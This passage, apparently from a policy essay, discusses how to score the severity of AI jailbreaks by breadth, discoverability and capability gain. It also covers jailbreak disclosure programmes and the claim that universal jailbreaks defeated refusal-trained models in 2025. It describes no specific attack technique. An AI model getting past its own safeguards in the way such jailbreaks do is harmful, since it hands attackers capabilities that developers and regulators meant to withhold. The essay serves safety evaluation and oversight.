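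A rule that covered only universal jailbreaks would miss some serious ones. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that narrower jailbreaks in high-risk fields are still dangerous and that outside researchers need better ways to report them. On 30 June, Anthropic announced a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks and said it was creating a team to monitor reports at all hours. This should speed up fixes, but the developer still decides how severe each reported jailbreak is. A failure criterion could settle a dispute like the one over Fable 5 only if someone without a stake in the product scored the severity.

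The scale measures how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond the tools already available, so a model such as GLM-5.3 can also lower the score of a jailbreak that unlocks similar abilities in Fable 5. A developer could then truthfully say that its product added little risk, but that would not reassure a government worried about the total risk of cyberattacks.

Despite these problems, the scale is clear enough to apply to a dangerous model protected only by refusal training. According to Anthropic, universal jailbreaks already worked on most such models in 2025. These jailbreaks would score highly for breadth and discoverability, and also for capability gain if the model offered attackers abilities they couldn't get elsewhere. The model's safety case would have failed on the day of release under almost any limit a developer might set.
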